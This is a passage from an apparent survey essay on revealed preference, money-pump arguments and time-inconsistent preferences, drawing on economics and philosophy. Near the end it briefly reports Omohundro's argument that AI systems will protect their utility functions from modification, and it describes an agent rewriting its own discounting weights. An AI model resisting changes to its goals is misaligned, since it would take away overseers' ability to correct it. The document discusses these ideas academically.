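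She may still be maximising utility, however. Every time she turned down an affordable bundle, it cost exactly as much as the one she bought, so she might be indifferent between A, B and C. One utility function that fits her choices sets a bundle's utility equal to the lowest amount, in dollars, that it would cost in any of the three weeks. A, B and C each have a utility of 8, and nothing she could buy for $8 in any of those weeks has a higher utility.

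The generalised axiom allows ties like these because it forbids a cycle only if the shopper turned down a cheaper bundle at some point in the cycle. We can exclude ties by changing the prices and giving her $10 a week.

| Week | Price of an apple, a pear and a plum | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2, $1, $3 | $10 | $11 | $9 | A |
| 2 | $3, $2, $1 | $9 | $10 | $11 | B |
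| 3 | $1, $3, $2 | $11 | $9 | $10 | C |

She still satisfies the weak axiom. But now, each week, she could have bought the bundle she turned down and had $1 left for more fruit. If she always likes having more, she can't be indifferent between the three bundles.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the utility function for a record that satisfies this axiom can be continuous and increasing, with diminishing returns. His theorem also provides a way to look for the function. For each purchase i, at prices pᵢ, we try to find a utility uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which is roughly the value of an extra dollar at the time. They must satisfy

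uᵢ ≤ uⱼ + λⱼpⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ)

for every pair of purchases i and j. In other words, if a bundle would have cost a dollar less than what she bought, its utility must be lower by at least the value of a dollar. C cost a dollar less than A in week 1, so its utility must be lower than A's. In the same way, B's must be lower than C's, and A's lower than B's. No numbers can do this, for the same reason that no numbers could represent Ann's ranking of the three flats.

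Transitivity also has a much less obvious consequence for demand curves than the law of demand. Suppose that when butter goes up by $1 a pack, with compensation, a household buys three more tubs of margarine a year. If the household maximises utility, then when margarine goes up by $1 a tub, with compensation, it must buy three more packs of butter a year. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry, and it is strictly true only for very small price changes. It holds because, for someone with a single utility function, the total compensation for several price changes doesn't depend on the order in which they happen.

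The weak axiom doesn't imply Slutsky symmetry, so we can test the two separately. Quah (2000), in *Weak Axiomatic Demand Theory*, reports that data on total purchases support the compensated law but give considerably less support to symmetry. This is not strong evidence against individual utility maximisation, because the combined purchases of utility-maximising households need not look like those of a single utility maximiser, and may violate even the weak axiom. But the compensated law, the part of demand theory that market data support best, doesn't need transitivity.

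### Demand theory with cyclic preferences

Wayne Shafer showed in 1974 how to describe a shopper who has intransitive preferences but can still choose, unlike Ann, who couldn't choose between all three flats because her preferences ran in a cycle. He used a function that gives a number to each pair of bundles rather than to each bundle. Regret theory likewise gives a number to each pair of gambles.

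Quah builds such a function from the prices at which the shopper buys each bundle. To compare two bundles, we calculate what share of her income each would cost at the prices at which she buys the other. She prefers the one that would cost more. In the first version of the fruit example, A costs $9 in the week she buys C, while C costs $8 in the week she buys A, so she prefers A to C by 1/8 of her income. She also prefers C to B and B to A by the same amount. The function describes all three preferences, which no utility function could do.

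She can still choose because goods, unlike flats, come in many combinations. Quah proves that a shopper has a best affordable bundle at any prices if, roughly, she always wants more and is happy to mix, meaning that if she likes two bundles at least as much as a third, she likes any mixture of them at least as much as the third. "Best" here means only that she prefers nothing else she can afford. He also proves the converse under mild conditions, that any pattern of demand that satisfies the weak axiom could come from such preferences, whether or not they are transitive.

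Markets can also have prices at which supply equals demand when preferences are intransitive. Economists usually prove that such prices exist with a difficult fixed-point theorem. Quah gives a simpler proof for markets in which total demand, minus what people already have, satisfies the weak axiom.

Measures of how much buyers gain from a change in price are less secure. Economists often use consumer surplus, which is roughly the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. They calculate it from the area beside a demand curve. Fountain (1981), in *Consumer Surplus when Preferences are Intransitive*, shows that this calculation is still possible with compensated demand curves if preferences are intransitive, but the result is then only a hypothetical compensation payment, not a measure of the change in utility.

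The fruit buyer shows why. When week 1 prices change to week 2 prices, she switches from A to B, which she prefers to A. The next price change moves her to C, which she prefers to B. If prices then return to their week 1 levels, she goes back to A, which she prefers to C. By her own preferences she has gained from all three changes, so a measure of her utility would have to rise three times and still end where it started.

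### Testing individual purchases

Becker's random buyer obeys the law of demand only on average. Her individual purchases can break the weak axiom, so a researcher who examines them may be able to tell her from a utility maximiser. In a budget experiment, people choose bundles at several sets of prices, and researchers check whether their choices satisfy the axioms.

Such a test can be too easy to pass. The shopper with $10 could buy apples at $1 and pears at $2 in one week, and apples at $2 and pears at $1 in the next. She breaks the weak axiom if she buys fewer than 3⅓ apples in the first week and fewer than 3⅓ pears in the second. If she divides her money at random each week, each of these happens a third of the time. Both happen only a ninth of the time, so she passes the test 89% of the time without having any preferences. If she took ten separate tests like this, she would pass all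 ten about 31% of the time.

We therefore learn little from a high pass rate until we know how often random buyers would pass. Moscati and Tubaro's *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011) surveys six experiments on individual demand that used Becker's random buyer as the rival hypothesis. This is a better use of his result than citing it as a reason not to worry about irrational buyers, because it lets us test whether utility theory explains demand better than random choice does.

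In some laboratory experiments most people's choices fit the generalised axiom, but in others many don't. Some researchers also put a money value on each violation, since a shopper who wastes a few cents is a less serious problem for the theory than one who wastes half her income. Some studies of household spending reject the axiom, but Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford found in 2003 that the long-run spending of most income groups was consistent with it.

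Spending records can be an even easier test to pass than experiments. A household that gets richer every year can usually afford last year's purchases this year, but couldn't have afforded this year's purchases last year. When this is so, it can't break the axiom, whatever it buys. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing prices and incomes so that each budget allows some bundles that the others don't.

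### Orderly demand from arbitrary values

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory's assumptions by its predictions, not by whether the assumptions are realistic. On this view, it doesn't matter if shoppers never think about utility, so long as they behave as if they maximised it. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) use this argument against utility theory in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*. If buyers who choose at random also produce downward-sloping demand curves, they argue, Friedman's test gives no reason to prefer the assumption that buyers are rational.

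The choice between the two assumptions matters when economists judge whether a market benefits people. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer describe a buyer who would pay up to $5,000 for a car and a seller who would accept as little as $4,000. If they agree on $4,500, each gains $500. But this conclusion assumes that the buyer knows what the car is worth to him and acts on it. If he bought at random, he might pay $4,500 for a car that he valued at $3,000. The demand curve could look the same, but we could no longer infer that trade had made him better off.

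Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, makes the same point about welfare in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). Becker took his result to mean that economists could go on assuming rational buyers, because the assumption made no difference to market demand. Shalizi objects that this is a reason to drop the assumption, at least until someone finds independent support for it.

Defenders of utility theory can fairly answer that it predicts more than downward-sloping demand. It also rules out revealed-preference cycles and requires Slutsky symmetry, and an individual who buys at random need not satisfy either condition. But the case for utility maximisation then has to rest on those predictions, for which the evidence is mixed, rather than on the law of demand.

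Real people, like the imaginary random buyers, can have orderly demand without stable values. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2006) argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that people's responses to price can be sensible even when the values they start from are arbitrary. In their best-known experiment, they asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered more, although the number had nothing to do with what the products were worth. Their offers were still sensible relative to one another, since they generally offered more for the better of two similar products.

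An arbitrary starting value can produce an orderly demand curve. Suppose a shopper always values a second box of chocolates at three-quarters of the first and a third box at half of the first. If a low number leads her to value the first box at $10, the second is worth $7.50 to her and the third $5. She buys one box at $9, two at $7 and three at $4. If a high number leads her to value the first box at $40, she buys one at $35, two at $25 and three at $15. Her demand curve slopes down in both cases, and we could fit a utility function to either. But an irrelevant number determines whether she buys one box or three at $9.

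Ariely and colleagues conclude that orderly responses to price are necessary but not sufficient for the usual theory of value, a point they say Becker was perhaps the first to make explicitly. Someone who maximises a stable utility function will usually buy less when the price rises, but so will someone who chooses at random, someone with cyclic preferences and someone whose willingness to pay depends on an irrelevant number. The law of demand is therefore only weak evidence that people maximise utility.

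## Will an agent with cyclic preferences lose by trading?

In 1955 Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published an example about a man choosing among three academic jobs, and credited the idea to Norman Dalkey.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gets more prestige for only slightly less money. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more. Suppose the dean has offered him A and charges $20 for each swap. The candidate swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

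This is the standard money pump, though Gustafsson (2022) suggests in *Money-Pump Arguments* that its inventors only meant to show that the candidate would regret whichever job he chose. The name "money pump" dates from 1965.

### What the dean needs

The candidate must be willing to pay some sum, however small, to swap any option for one he prefers, such as A for C. The payments also mustn't add up to enough to change his preferences, so he must still prefer A with $60 less to B with $40 less. If even the smallest coin is too much for him, Gustafsson suggests offering him the swap in exchange for a small chance of having to pay.

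His preferences must also concern which contract he holds, not how he came to hold it. If he hated buying back something he had given away, he might refuse the third swap. His preferences must also stay fixed, since a man who only changed his mind between swaps, like Green with his Canadian dollars, wouldn't have cyclic preferences.

Finally, the dean must know these preferences. If he offers B in exchange for A, the candidate will simply refuse.

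### An agent that looks ahead

The candidate has so far treated each offer as if it were the last. The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who saw what was coming would stop trading. Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* that anyone, however rational, can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do. So to be fair to the candidate, the dean must announce the whole series of offers in advance.

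The candidate can then use backward induction. He works out what he would do at the last offer, uses that to decide what he would do at the one before, and so on back to the start.

| Offer | If he accepts, he ends up with | If he refuses, he ends up with | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: A for B | A, less $60 | B, less $40 | Accept |
| Second: B for C | A, less $60 | C, less $20 | Refuse |
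| First: C for A | C, less $20 | A | Accept |

At the second offer he knows that accepting would lead him to accept the third, so he refuses. He therefore pays $20 once, for a job he prefers to the one he had. He would refuse even the first offer if he preferred A with $60 less to C with $20 less. Either way, he doesn't end up with anything he likes less than A, because he correctly predicts where each choice will lead.

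### Pumps that work despite foresight

Rabinowicz once argued that foresight protects people with cyclic preferences, but in 1997 he found that it doesn't if the trader is persistent. Suppose the dean will meet the candidate three times and repeat any offer the candidate refuses. The table shows every position the candidate could be in, with the last meeting at the top.

| Meeting | Swaps so far | If he accepts, he ends up with | If he refuses, he ends up with |
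|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 2 | A, less $60 | B, less $40 |
| Third | 1 | B, less $40 | C, less $20 |
| Third | 0 | C, less $20 | A |
| Second | 1 | A, less $60 | B, less $40 |
| Second | 0 | B, less $40 | C, less $20 |
| First | 0 | A, less $60 | B, less $40 |

In every row he prefers the result of accepting, so he accepts all three swaps and loses $60, even though he knew from the start that this would happen. Refusing a swap now reduces the total by one instead of ending the series, and he always prefers the result of one more swap.

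This argument requires the candidate to trust himself to choose rationally even after he has made an irrational choice. Gustafsson points out that the candidate might not. If he expected to choose badly after accepting the first swap, he ought to refuse it, so accepting it would be irrational. He would then be expecting mistakes only after he had already made one, and it is hard to see why rationality should forbid that.

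Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump avoids this problem by requiring payment first. The candidate again starts with A, and the dean announces three offers. If the candidate accepts one, the dean makes no more offers.

```
Offer 1: pay $20 and keep A -- accept --> A, less $20
   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 2: swap A for B, free -- accept --> B
   |
 refuse
   |
Offer 3: swap A for C, free -- accept --> C
   |
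 refuse
   |
   A
```

At offer 3 he would take C, which he prefers to A. At offer 2 he is therefore choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So at offer 1 he is choosing between B and A with $20 less. He prefers A with $20 less, so he pays $20 for a contract he could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

Here backward induction tells him to accept the first offer, which ends the series, so he needn't trust himself to choose rationally after a mistake. Gustafsson proves by contradiction that paying the $20 at offer 1 is the only rational choice. Suppose the candidate could reach offer 3 without having chosen irrationally. He would then take C, and would know this at offer 2, so refusing B there would have been irrational. He therefore can't reach offer 3 rationally. Now suppose he could reach offer 2 rationally. He would take B, because refusing it would be irrational, and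 he would know this at offer 1. Refusing to pay the $20 would then have been irrational, so he can't reach offer 2 rationally either.

The dean can charge more by adding offers at the beginning. Suppose he first offers A for $40, then B for $20, then C for $20, and then the three offers above. The candidate prefers each offer to what he would get by waiting, so he pays $40 for A. Gustafsson describes a pump of this kind that takes more than $1,000,000 if the agent's preferences remain cyclic as it gets poorer.

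### From a loss to a charge of irrationality

Gustafsson needs several further principles to conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational. One is that it is irrational to knowingly pay a trader for something you could have kept for free. Another, which he calls decision-tree separability, is that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen, not on offers you have already refused. He also assumes that if some preferences would force you to act irrationally in even one possible situation, it is irrational to have them in every situation, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck.

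The last of these principles means that the dean need not exist. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects, or that avoiding them is useful. So we can't use his argument to work out how often people with such preferences will lose money.

The first principle rules out paying a trader for what you already had, but not every choice that leaves you with less than you could have got. If it ruled out all such choices, even someone with perfectly orderly preferences could not always follow it. Suppose a trader keeps offering you another dollar, without end, but takes everything back and charges you a fee if you never stop. Wherever you stop, you could have had another dollar.

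### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Ned McClennen defended resolute choice, the policy of making a plan and following it even when you would otherwise prefer to do something else. A resolute candidate could plan to refuse all the dean's offers. At offer 3 he would turn down C, although he prefers it to A, and leave with A and all his money.

To do this he must be able to choose a plan, whereas Ann couldn't choose among her three flats. Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if it leaves the agent with no acceptable choice from the whole set, and benign if the agent can still choose. One rule that makes cycles benign excludes an option only if some other option beats it and also beats everything the excluded option beats. The candidate can then choose A, B or C, but not A with $20 less, because A beats that option and also beats B, the only option that A with $20 less beats.

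In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson responds to several versions of the policy. If the candidate still prefers C when he refuses it, he is acting against his own preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If making the plan changes his preferences so that he wants A most, he escapes the pump by giving up his cyclic preferences, so the argument has succeeded. If the plan somehow makes him unable to accept later offers, he has an option that the original problem left out, and we can add it with a cost high enough to make it unattractive.

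A candidate might instead want to keep to his past plans for their own sake, or dislike paying for something he could have had for free. Gustafsson replies that past plans and lost opportunities are sunk costs, and that it is irrational to care about them for their own sake.

These replies concern whether resolute choice is rational, and they don't show that a resolute agent would lose money. If the candidate can refuse C at offer 3, he leaves with $20 more than someone who follows backward induction, even if refusing is irrational. Whether a trader can exploit an agent therefore depends on how the agent makes and keeps plans as well as on its preferences.

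Rabinowicz agrees that a resolute agent escapes the money pump, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to each action separately rather than to a whole series. He also doubts that losing money to a pump proves that the agent's preferences are irrational, and compares the agent to someone who expects to be brainwashed.

Suppose a woman thinks that a claim is 80% likely to be true, but knows that brainwashing tonight will lower her estimate to 20%. A bookmaker offers to sell her, for $75, a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Tomorrow he will offer to buy it back for $25 and she will gladly sell, so if she buys the ticket she is certain to lose $50. If she refuses, he will return tomorrow and offer her $25 for a promise to give him $100 if the claim is true. She will accept, although by today's estimate the promise will cost her $80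 on average, for an expected net loss of $55. She therefore buys the ticket, because losing $50 for certain is better than losing $55 on average. Her present beliefs are not at fault, since she has good reason to distrust her future ones.

Rabinowicz concludes that we should ask whether an attitude has good grounds as well as whether it has bad consequences. One of his examples of a cycle involves a lawn that people cross to save time. One more crossing never does visible damage, so it always seems better to allow it. But enough crossings ruin the lawn, and having none would have been better. Someone with these preferences can give a reason for each of them. A critic must therefore find fault with those reasons as well as point out the bad consequences, though having reasons doesn't show that the cycle is rational.

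### What people lose in practice

Experimenters have put people through real money pumps. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, studied people who chose a safer bet but put a higher price on a long shot. As Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) recount in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, the experimenters put anyone who gave inconsistent answers through a cycle of trades that lost them money. People quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they stayed more careful when they met new pairs of bets.

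Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren (2003) later found that the lesson extended to hypothetical bets, including some with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that people could learn it from made-up examples, without losing any money themselves. In the 2003 experiment, people mainly lowered the prices they put on the long shots, which suggests that they were correcting their prices rather than their choices. Since some reversals come from how people set prices, these experiments are only indirect evidence about what a money pump would do to a real preference cycle.

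People don't seem to learn the same lesson from ordinary trading. Loomes and colleagues had 175 students buy and sell two bets in repeated auctions in which nobody exploited their inconsistencies. One bet gave a 19% chance of £18 and the other an 81% chance of £4. The students later chose between the two.

| Prices taken from | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
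|---|---|---|
| First round of selling | 49 | 10 |
| Sixth round of selling | 42 | 19 |
| First round of buying | 39 | 10 |
| Sixth round of buying | 41 | 12 |

The selling prices became a little less lopsided, but the total number of reversals rose from 59 to 61. People seem to need a visible loss caused directly by their inconsistency before they correct it, and these auctions didn't produce one.

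Supermarket records let us estimate how much money a trader could take from ordinary shoppers. The shopper described earlier spent $10 a week on apples and pears, though each week's fruit would have cost only $8 at the other week's prices. If a trader bought both bundles at those lower prices and sold her each for the $10 she was willing to pay, he would make $4, or 20% of the $20 she spent.

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, call this percentage the money pump index. If she buys x at prices p and x′ at prices p′, it is

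(p·x − p·x′ + p′·x′ − p′·x) / (p·x + p′·x′).

For longer cycles we add up the savings in the same way. The shopper who bought A, B and C in turn for $10 each could have saved $1 every week, so her index is 3/30, or 10%.

Echenique and colleagues calculated the index for 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern US city between 1991 and 1993. Of these, 396 broke the generalised axiom of revealed preference at least once. But the typical violation was worth only about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average of $213 a month. Poorer, older and less educated households tended to have more severe violations.

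Even this may overstate the inconsistency. The recorded prices weren't always what shoppers paid, and Echenique and colleagues couldn't rule out that these errors explained the violations. But their test tends to miss real inconsistencies, so their result is weak evidence that the households were consistent.

The size of a violation also depends on how we measure it. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on each of three bundles that form a cycle, and the bundles she turned down would have saved her $0.01, $3 and $3. Sydney Afriat's older index measures how much waste we must overlook for the cycle to disappear. Here that is only 0.1%, because ignoring the one-cent saving is enough. The money pump index counts all three savings and comes to about 20%.

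No trader collected any of this money, and Echenique and colleagues describe their trader as a fictional character. To collect it, a real trader would have had to predict the prices and purchases, store the food, and persuade the shoppers to buy from him.

### Would markets remove such agents?

Hudík thinks economists should use the money pump to illustrate a different argument, which goes back to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. On this view, the pump shows that people with cyclic preferences might not survive in a competitive market, not that they are unreasonable. If they don't survive, the agents that remain will mostly have transitive preferences, and economists can assume transitivity even if nobody is rational by nature.

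This selection argument requires exploiters to be common. In the LessWrong discussion *Real-world examples of money-pumping*, the original poster had searched for several months without finding a clear case. Commenters suggested casinos, but a gambler may be paying for excitement. Another suggestion was a man who kept buying games consoles and selling them cheaply to pay his rent, but he may just have been bad at budgeting. One commenter argued that finding a cycle may cost more than a trader could earn before the victim noticed. Competition should reduce the trader's earnings further. If the dean charges $20 for a swap, somebody else can offer it for $10, and the fee will tend to fall towards the cost of arranging the swap.

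The losses also have to be large enough to matter. A firm that keeps losing money goes bankrupt, but a household that wastes $12.80 on groceries can still shop the next week. For biological evolution to remove cyclic preferences, the losses would have to leave people with fewer surviving descendants, which is a much stronger claim than that they have less money.

Even frequent and costly exploitation need not make people's preferences consistent, because they may have easier ways to protect themselves. Loomes and colleagues point out that most people encounter obvious money pumps only as confidence tricks, and probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. The candidate could defeat the standard pump by refusing to buy back anything he had given up, and the upfront pump by refusing to pay for what he already had. He would miss an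 occasional good deal, but he wouldn't have to work out a consistent ranking of everything he might be offered. Selection would then favour people who follow such rules, even if their preferences remained cyclic.

The argument is most convincing where professionals look for inconsistencies and can act on them at once. If a bank quoted exchange rates that let customers change dollars into euros, euros into yen, and yen back into more dollars than they started with, other traders would quickly profit at its expense until it changed the rates. This is a good reason to expect the bank's currency desk to quote consistent prices, but not to expect its traders to have consistent preferences when they choose where to live or what to eat.

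## Will an agent whose preferences change over time lose?

Suppose that the present-biased woman, who counts later rewards at 0.6 of their value, has a claim to the $100 due on day 30. On day 0 a dealer offers to exchange this claim, worth 60 to her, for one to the $120 due on day 31, worth 72, if she pays him $5. She accepts, since 72 − 5 is 67. On day 30 she wants the $100 after all, and the dealer offers to change the claims back for another $5. That would give her $95 now instead of something worth 72, so she accepts again. She ends up with the $100 she started with and is $10 poorer. (The dealer could have charged her almost $12 on day 0 and almost $28 on day 30.)

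She has no preference cycle on either day. The dealer makes money because she trades on two different days and doesn't expect to change her mind. If she works backwards from day 30, as the job candidate did with the dean's offers, she sees that the first trade will lead to the second. On day 0 the $100 is worth 60 to her, the fee she pays that day costs her 5, and the fee on day 30 costs her 3 (0.6 × 5). Making both trades is therefore worth 52, while keeping her claim is worth 60, so she declines the first trade.

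### What each agent loses

Economists call people naive if they don't foresee that their preferences will change and sophisticated if they do. The table shows how the woman does if she is naive, and how she does with each of the two remedies Strotz described.

| Type of agent | What she does | What she ends up with | Value on day 0 | Value on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Makes both trades | $100 on day 30, less $5 on day 0 and $5 on day 30 | 52 | 95 |
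| Plans around her later self | Refuses the first trade | $100 on day 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Binds herself | Pays $5 for an exchange she can't reverse | $120 on day 31, less $5 on day 0 | 67 | 72 |

(The last column ignores money she spent on day 0.)

The naive woman loses by her preferences on either day, because on both days she would rather have refused to trade at all. In the other two cases, whether she loses depends on which day's preferences we use. If she plans around her later self, she gets what she will want on day 30, but on day 0 she would have preferred to take the $120 and keep it. If she binds herself, she does better by her day-0 preferences, but on day 30 she has something worth 72 to her when she could have had 100.

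Foresight doesn't always save her money, either. Suppose she already holds the claim to $120 and knows that the dealer will offer his $5 exchange on day 30. If she does nothing, she will accept the offer and end up with $95 on day 30, which is worth 57 to her on day 0. If somebody offers to lock the claim for $5, she pays, because the claim minus the fee is worth 72 − 5 = 67 to her. She ends up with the same claim and $5 less, although she could have kept both the claim and the $5 by turning the dealer away on day 30. The woman in Rabinowicz's example who expects to be brainwashed also accepts a certain loss because she doesn't trust her later self.

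### Answering to earlier and later selves

*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma, 2017) cites the philosopher Brian Hedden for the view that every requirement of rationality concerns a person's attitudes and choices at a single time. On this view, a woman who disagrees with her earlier self is no more irrational than two people who disagree with each other. Even the naive woman made the right choice each day, given what she wanted and believed. If she did anything wrong, it was to ignore evidence that she would change her mind.

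This view is harder to accept when all her selves agree that she could have done better. In one of Thoma's examples, someone on a coffee break wants to watch one episode of a television series and then go back to work, but after one episode she will want to watch another.

| Time | Her ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Before the break | One episode, none, two |
| After the first episode | Two episodes, one, none |
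| After the break | One episode, none, two |

If she plans around her later self, she watches nothing, because she knows that if she starts she will watch two episodes. But at all three times she prefers one episode to none. She gives up the first episode only to avoid watching the second, and she would not have to if she could stop after one.

Some philosophers argue that it would be rational for her to watch one episode and stop, even though she will then want to continue. David Gauthier argues that we should judge whole methods of deliberating by how well they serve a person's preferences, and call an action rational if the best method recommends it. He proposes that someone who has made a resolution should keep it if she will do better by keeping it than if she had never made it. After the first episode, the viewer meets this condition, because without the resolution she would have watched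 nothing, and she still prefers one episode to none.

Thoma objects that after the first episode, the viewer would not consider this the best method. She would prefer one that let her resolve to watch two episodes and then do so. Gauthier also points out that the viewer may still want to stop after one episode on future days, and that a habit of giving in would prevent this. But a rule that made an exception for today would be even better by her preferences after the first episode.

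Edward McClennen treats the viewer's earlier and later selves as partners who both gain from cooperating. Thoma finds this unconvincing. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the arrangement. If they are one person, her new preferences have replaced the old ones, and she has no reason to act on the old ones, just as a farmer has no reason to help with a neighbour's harvest once the neighbour no longer wants help.

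Thoma argues that these arguments fail if we judge an action by the preferences the person has when she acts. She thinks we should judge it by the person's more basic desires instead. If the viewer wanted all along to get her work done, and her momentary preference for a second episode misrepresented what she wanted, then stopping is rational simply because it serves her desires. If her desires changed too, the difficulty remains. We can't tell from her choices alone which of these happened.

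This is a good reply to anyone who calls the viewer irrational for giving in. But if she stops after one episode, she gets something that all her selves prefer to nothing. As with the resolute job candidate, whether she has to lose depends partly on whether she can keep to a plan.

### Protection by competition

The woman with the $100 claim dealt with only one trader. Suppose that on day 30 a bank would pay her $118 for the $120 due the next day. On day 0, $118 on day 30 is worth 70.8 to her, which is more than the 60 she gets from the $100 claim. On day 30, $118 is better than $100. She should therefore take the $120 claim and sell it to the bank on day 30, and her two selves no longer disagree. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) makes the general point that anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money at a constant rate.

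Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a broader result. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves her with less than she started with, even if her preferences change over time and she is wrong about how she will behave. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with three days of consumption. We can think of it as food. A woman has 3 units for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Her utility today is

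ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the amounts she eats on the three days. Tomorrow she will give the third day half the weight of the second, but today she expects to weigh them equally.

| Stage | Food on each day with one trader | Food on each day with competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
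| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Today she wants to even out the next two days, and the single trader charges her as much as she will pay for it. Tomorrow she wants to move food forward again, and he charges her for that too. She ends up with less on every day. When traders compete, they exchange food one for one, because anyone who charged more would lose her business. She still changes her mind, but she gets back to where she started. (A woman who foresaw the change would keep her 3, 2 and 1 even with a single trader.)

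Laibson and Yariv assume that preferences are separable over time, so how much she values today's dinner doesn't depend on what she ate yesterday. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* shows that a condition called effective consistency can replace this assumption. Their result also requires trading to be free. In an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) say that when it isn't, money pumps are plausible only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour. The woman who paid $5 to lock her claim seems to be an exception, since she knew exactly what she would do. The result also concerns markets in which supply equals demand, and Gabrieli and Ghosal show that when preferences are time-inconsistent, there may be no prices that make them equal.

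Even when competition prevents money pumps, it can leave people worse off. In another of Laibson's examples, a woman who foresees her change of mind starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days. She trades her way to 3, 2 and 1, which is worse by the preferences she has on each day. She trades today because she can't stop herself from trading tomorrow, and if she waited she would end up with 2.5, 2.33 and 1.17, which she likes even less. She could avoid the problem by buying a binding contract today, but Laibson notes that another trader might help her undo it, and that a contract nobody can undo is risky if she has made a mistake.

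The result also weakens the argument that markets eliminate inconsistent agents. If competing traders can't money-pump people whose preferences change, those people won't go bankrupt that way. Money pumps would be rare in a competitive market even if many people had time-inconsistent preferences, so the rarity of pumps would not show that such preferences are rare.

### Planners that put things off

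An agent can also lose when nobody trades with it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe an artificial agent that cares only about rewards in the current step and the next one. It can collect one reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. At step 1 it plans to wait and take the 2/3 at step 2, but at step 2 it prefers to wait for the 3/4. The same thing happens at every later step, so it never collects the reward.

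An agent that discounts at a constant rate doesn't have this problem. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the first four rewards are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583 at step 1. The agent plans to take the reward at step 3, and it still wants to when step 3 arrives.

Foresight would help the agent with the two-step horizon. If it knows how its later selves will choose, it can treat them as other players in a game. It might expect to stop at any even-numbered step it reaches and to wait at any odd-numbered one. At step 2, waiting would mean getting nothing until step 4, which is too far off for it to care about, so it takes the 2/3. A pattern of stopping at odd-numbered steps is just as stable but worse for the agent at step 1, which would get only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter still regard the existence of several such patterns as a reason to avoid inconsistent discounting altogether.

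They also prove exactly which kinds of discounting are consistent. Write wₖ(t) for the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. The agent will keep to its plans in every possible environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number aₖ such that

wₖ(t) = aₖw₁(t)

for every t from k onwards. In other words, the agent may scale all its weights up or down together as time passes, but may not change their proportions. The present-biased woman breaks this condition. On day 0 she gives days 30 and 31 weights of 0.6 and 0.6, and on day 30 she gives them 1 and 0.6.

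Strotz's result, that only constant-rate discounting keeps plans stable, applies to weights that depend only on how far off a reward is. Lattimore and Hutter also allow the weights to change with the agent's age, and many other patterns of weights are then consistent. For example, an agent that gives equal weight to every reward up to step 1,000 and none to later ones will keep to its plans, because its cut-off doesn't move. The agent that put off its reward had a cut-off that moved one step later each time.

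Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's weights change only slightly in total, it loses only slightly by the standard it had at the start, so rounding errors in a computer's discount rate aren't a serious problem. They add that many game-playing programs look a fixed number of moves ahead, much like the agent that never collected its reward. This seldom causes serious problems, presumably because few games keep rewarding a player for waiting.

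### Would an agent rewrite its own preferences?

A person can't easily change how she discounts the future, but a computer program might be able to. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems will try to behave like rational economic agents, and that almost all of them will therefore protect their utility functions from modification. It isn't clear what this protection would involve for a time-inconsistent agent, because its rule for weighing delays leads it to abandon its plans, and it would have to change the rule to preserve them.

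Miller and Yampolskiy show how it could do so. Their agent gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Monday it compares 16 on Tuesday with 30 on Wednesday. They are worth 8 and 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. But suppose that on Monday it changes its weights to

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, the rewards are still worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

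The new weights satisfy Lattimore and Hutter's condition because each date now keeps the weight it had on Monday. They aren't constant-rate discounting, so an agent that repairs itself need not end up with the discounting economists usually assume. The result also depends on when the agent makes the change, because the first self to make it imposes its weights on all later selves. If the agent had waited until Tuesday, it would have made its preference for the 16 permanent instead.

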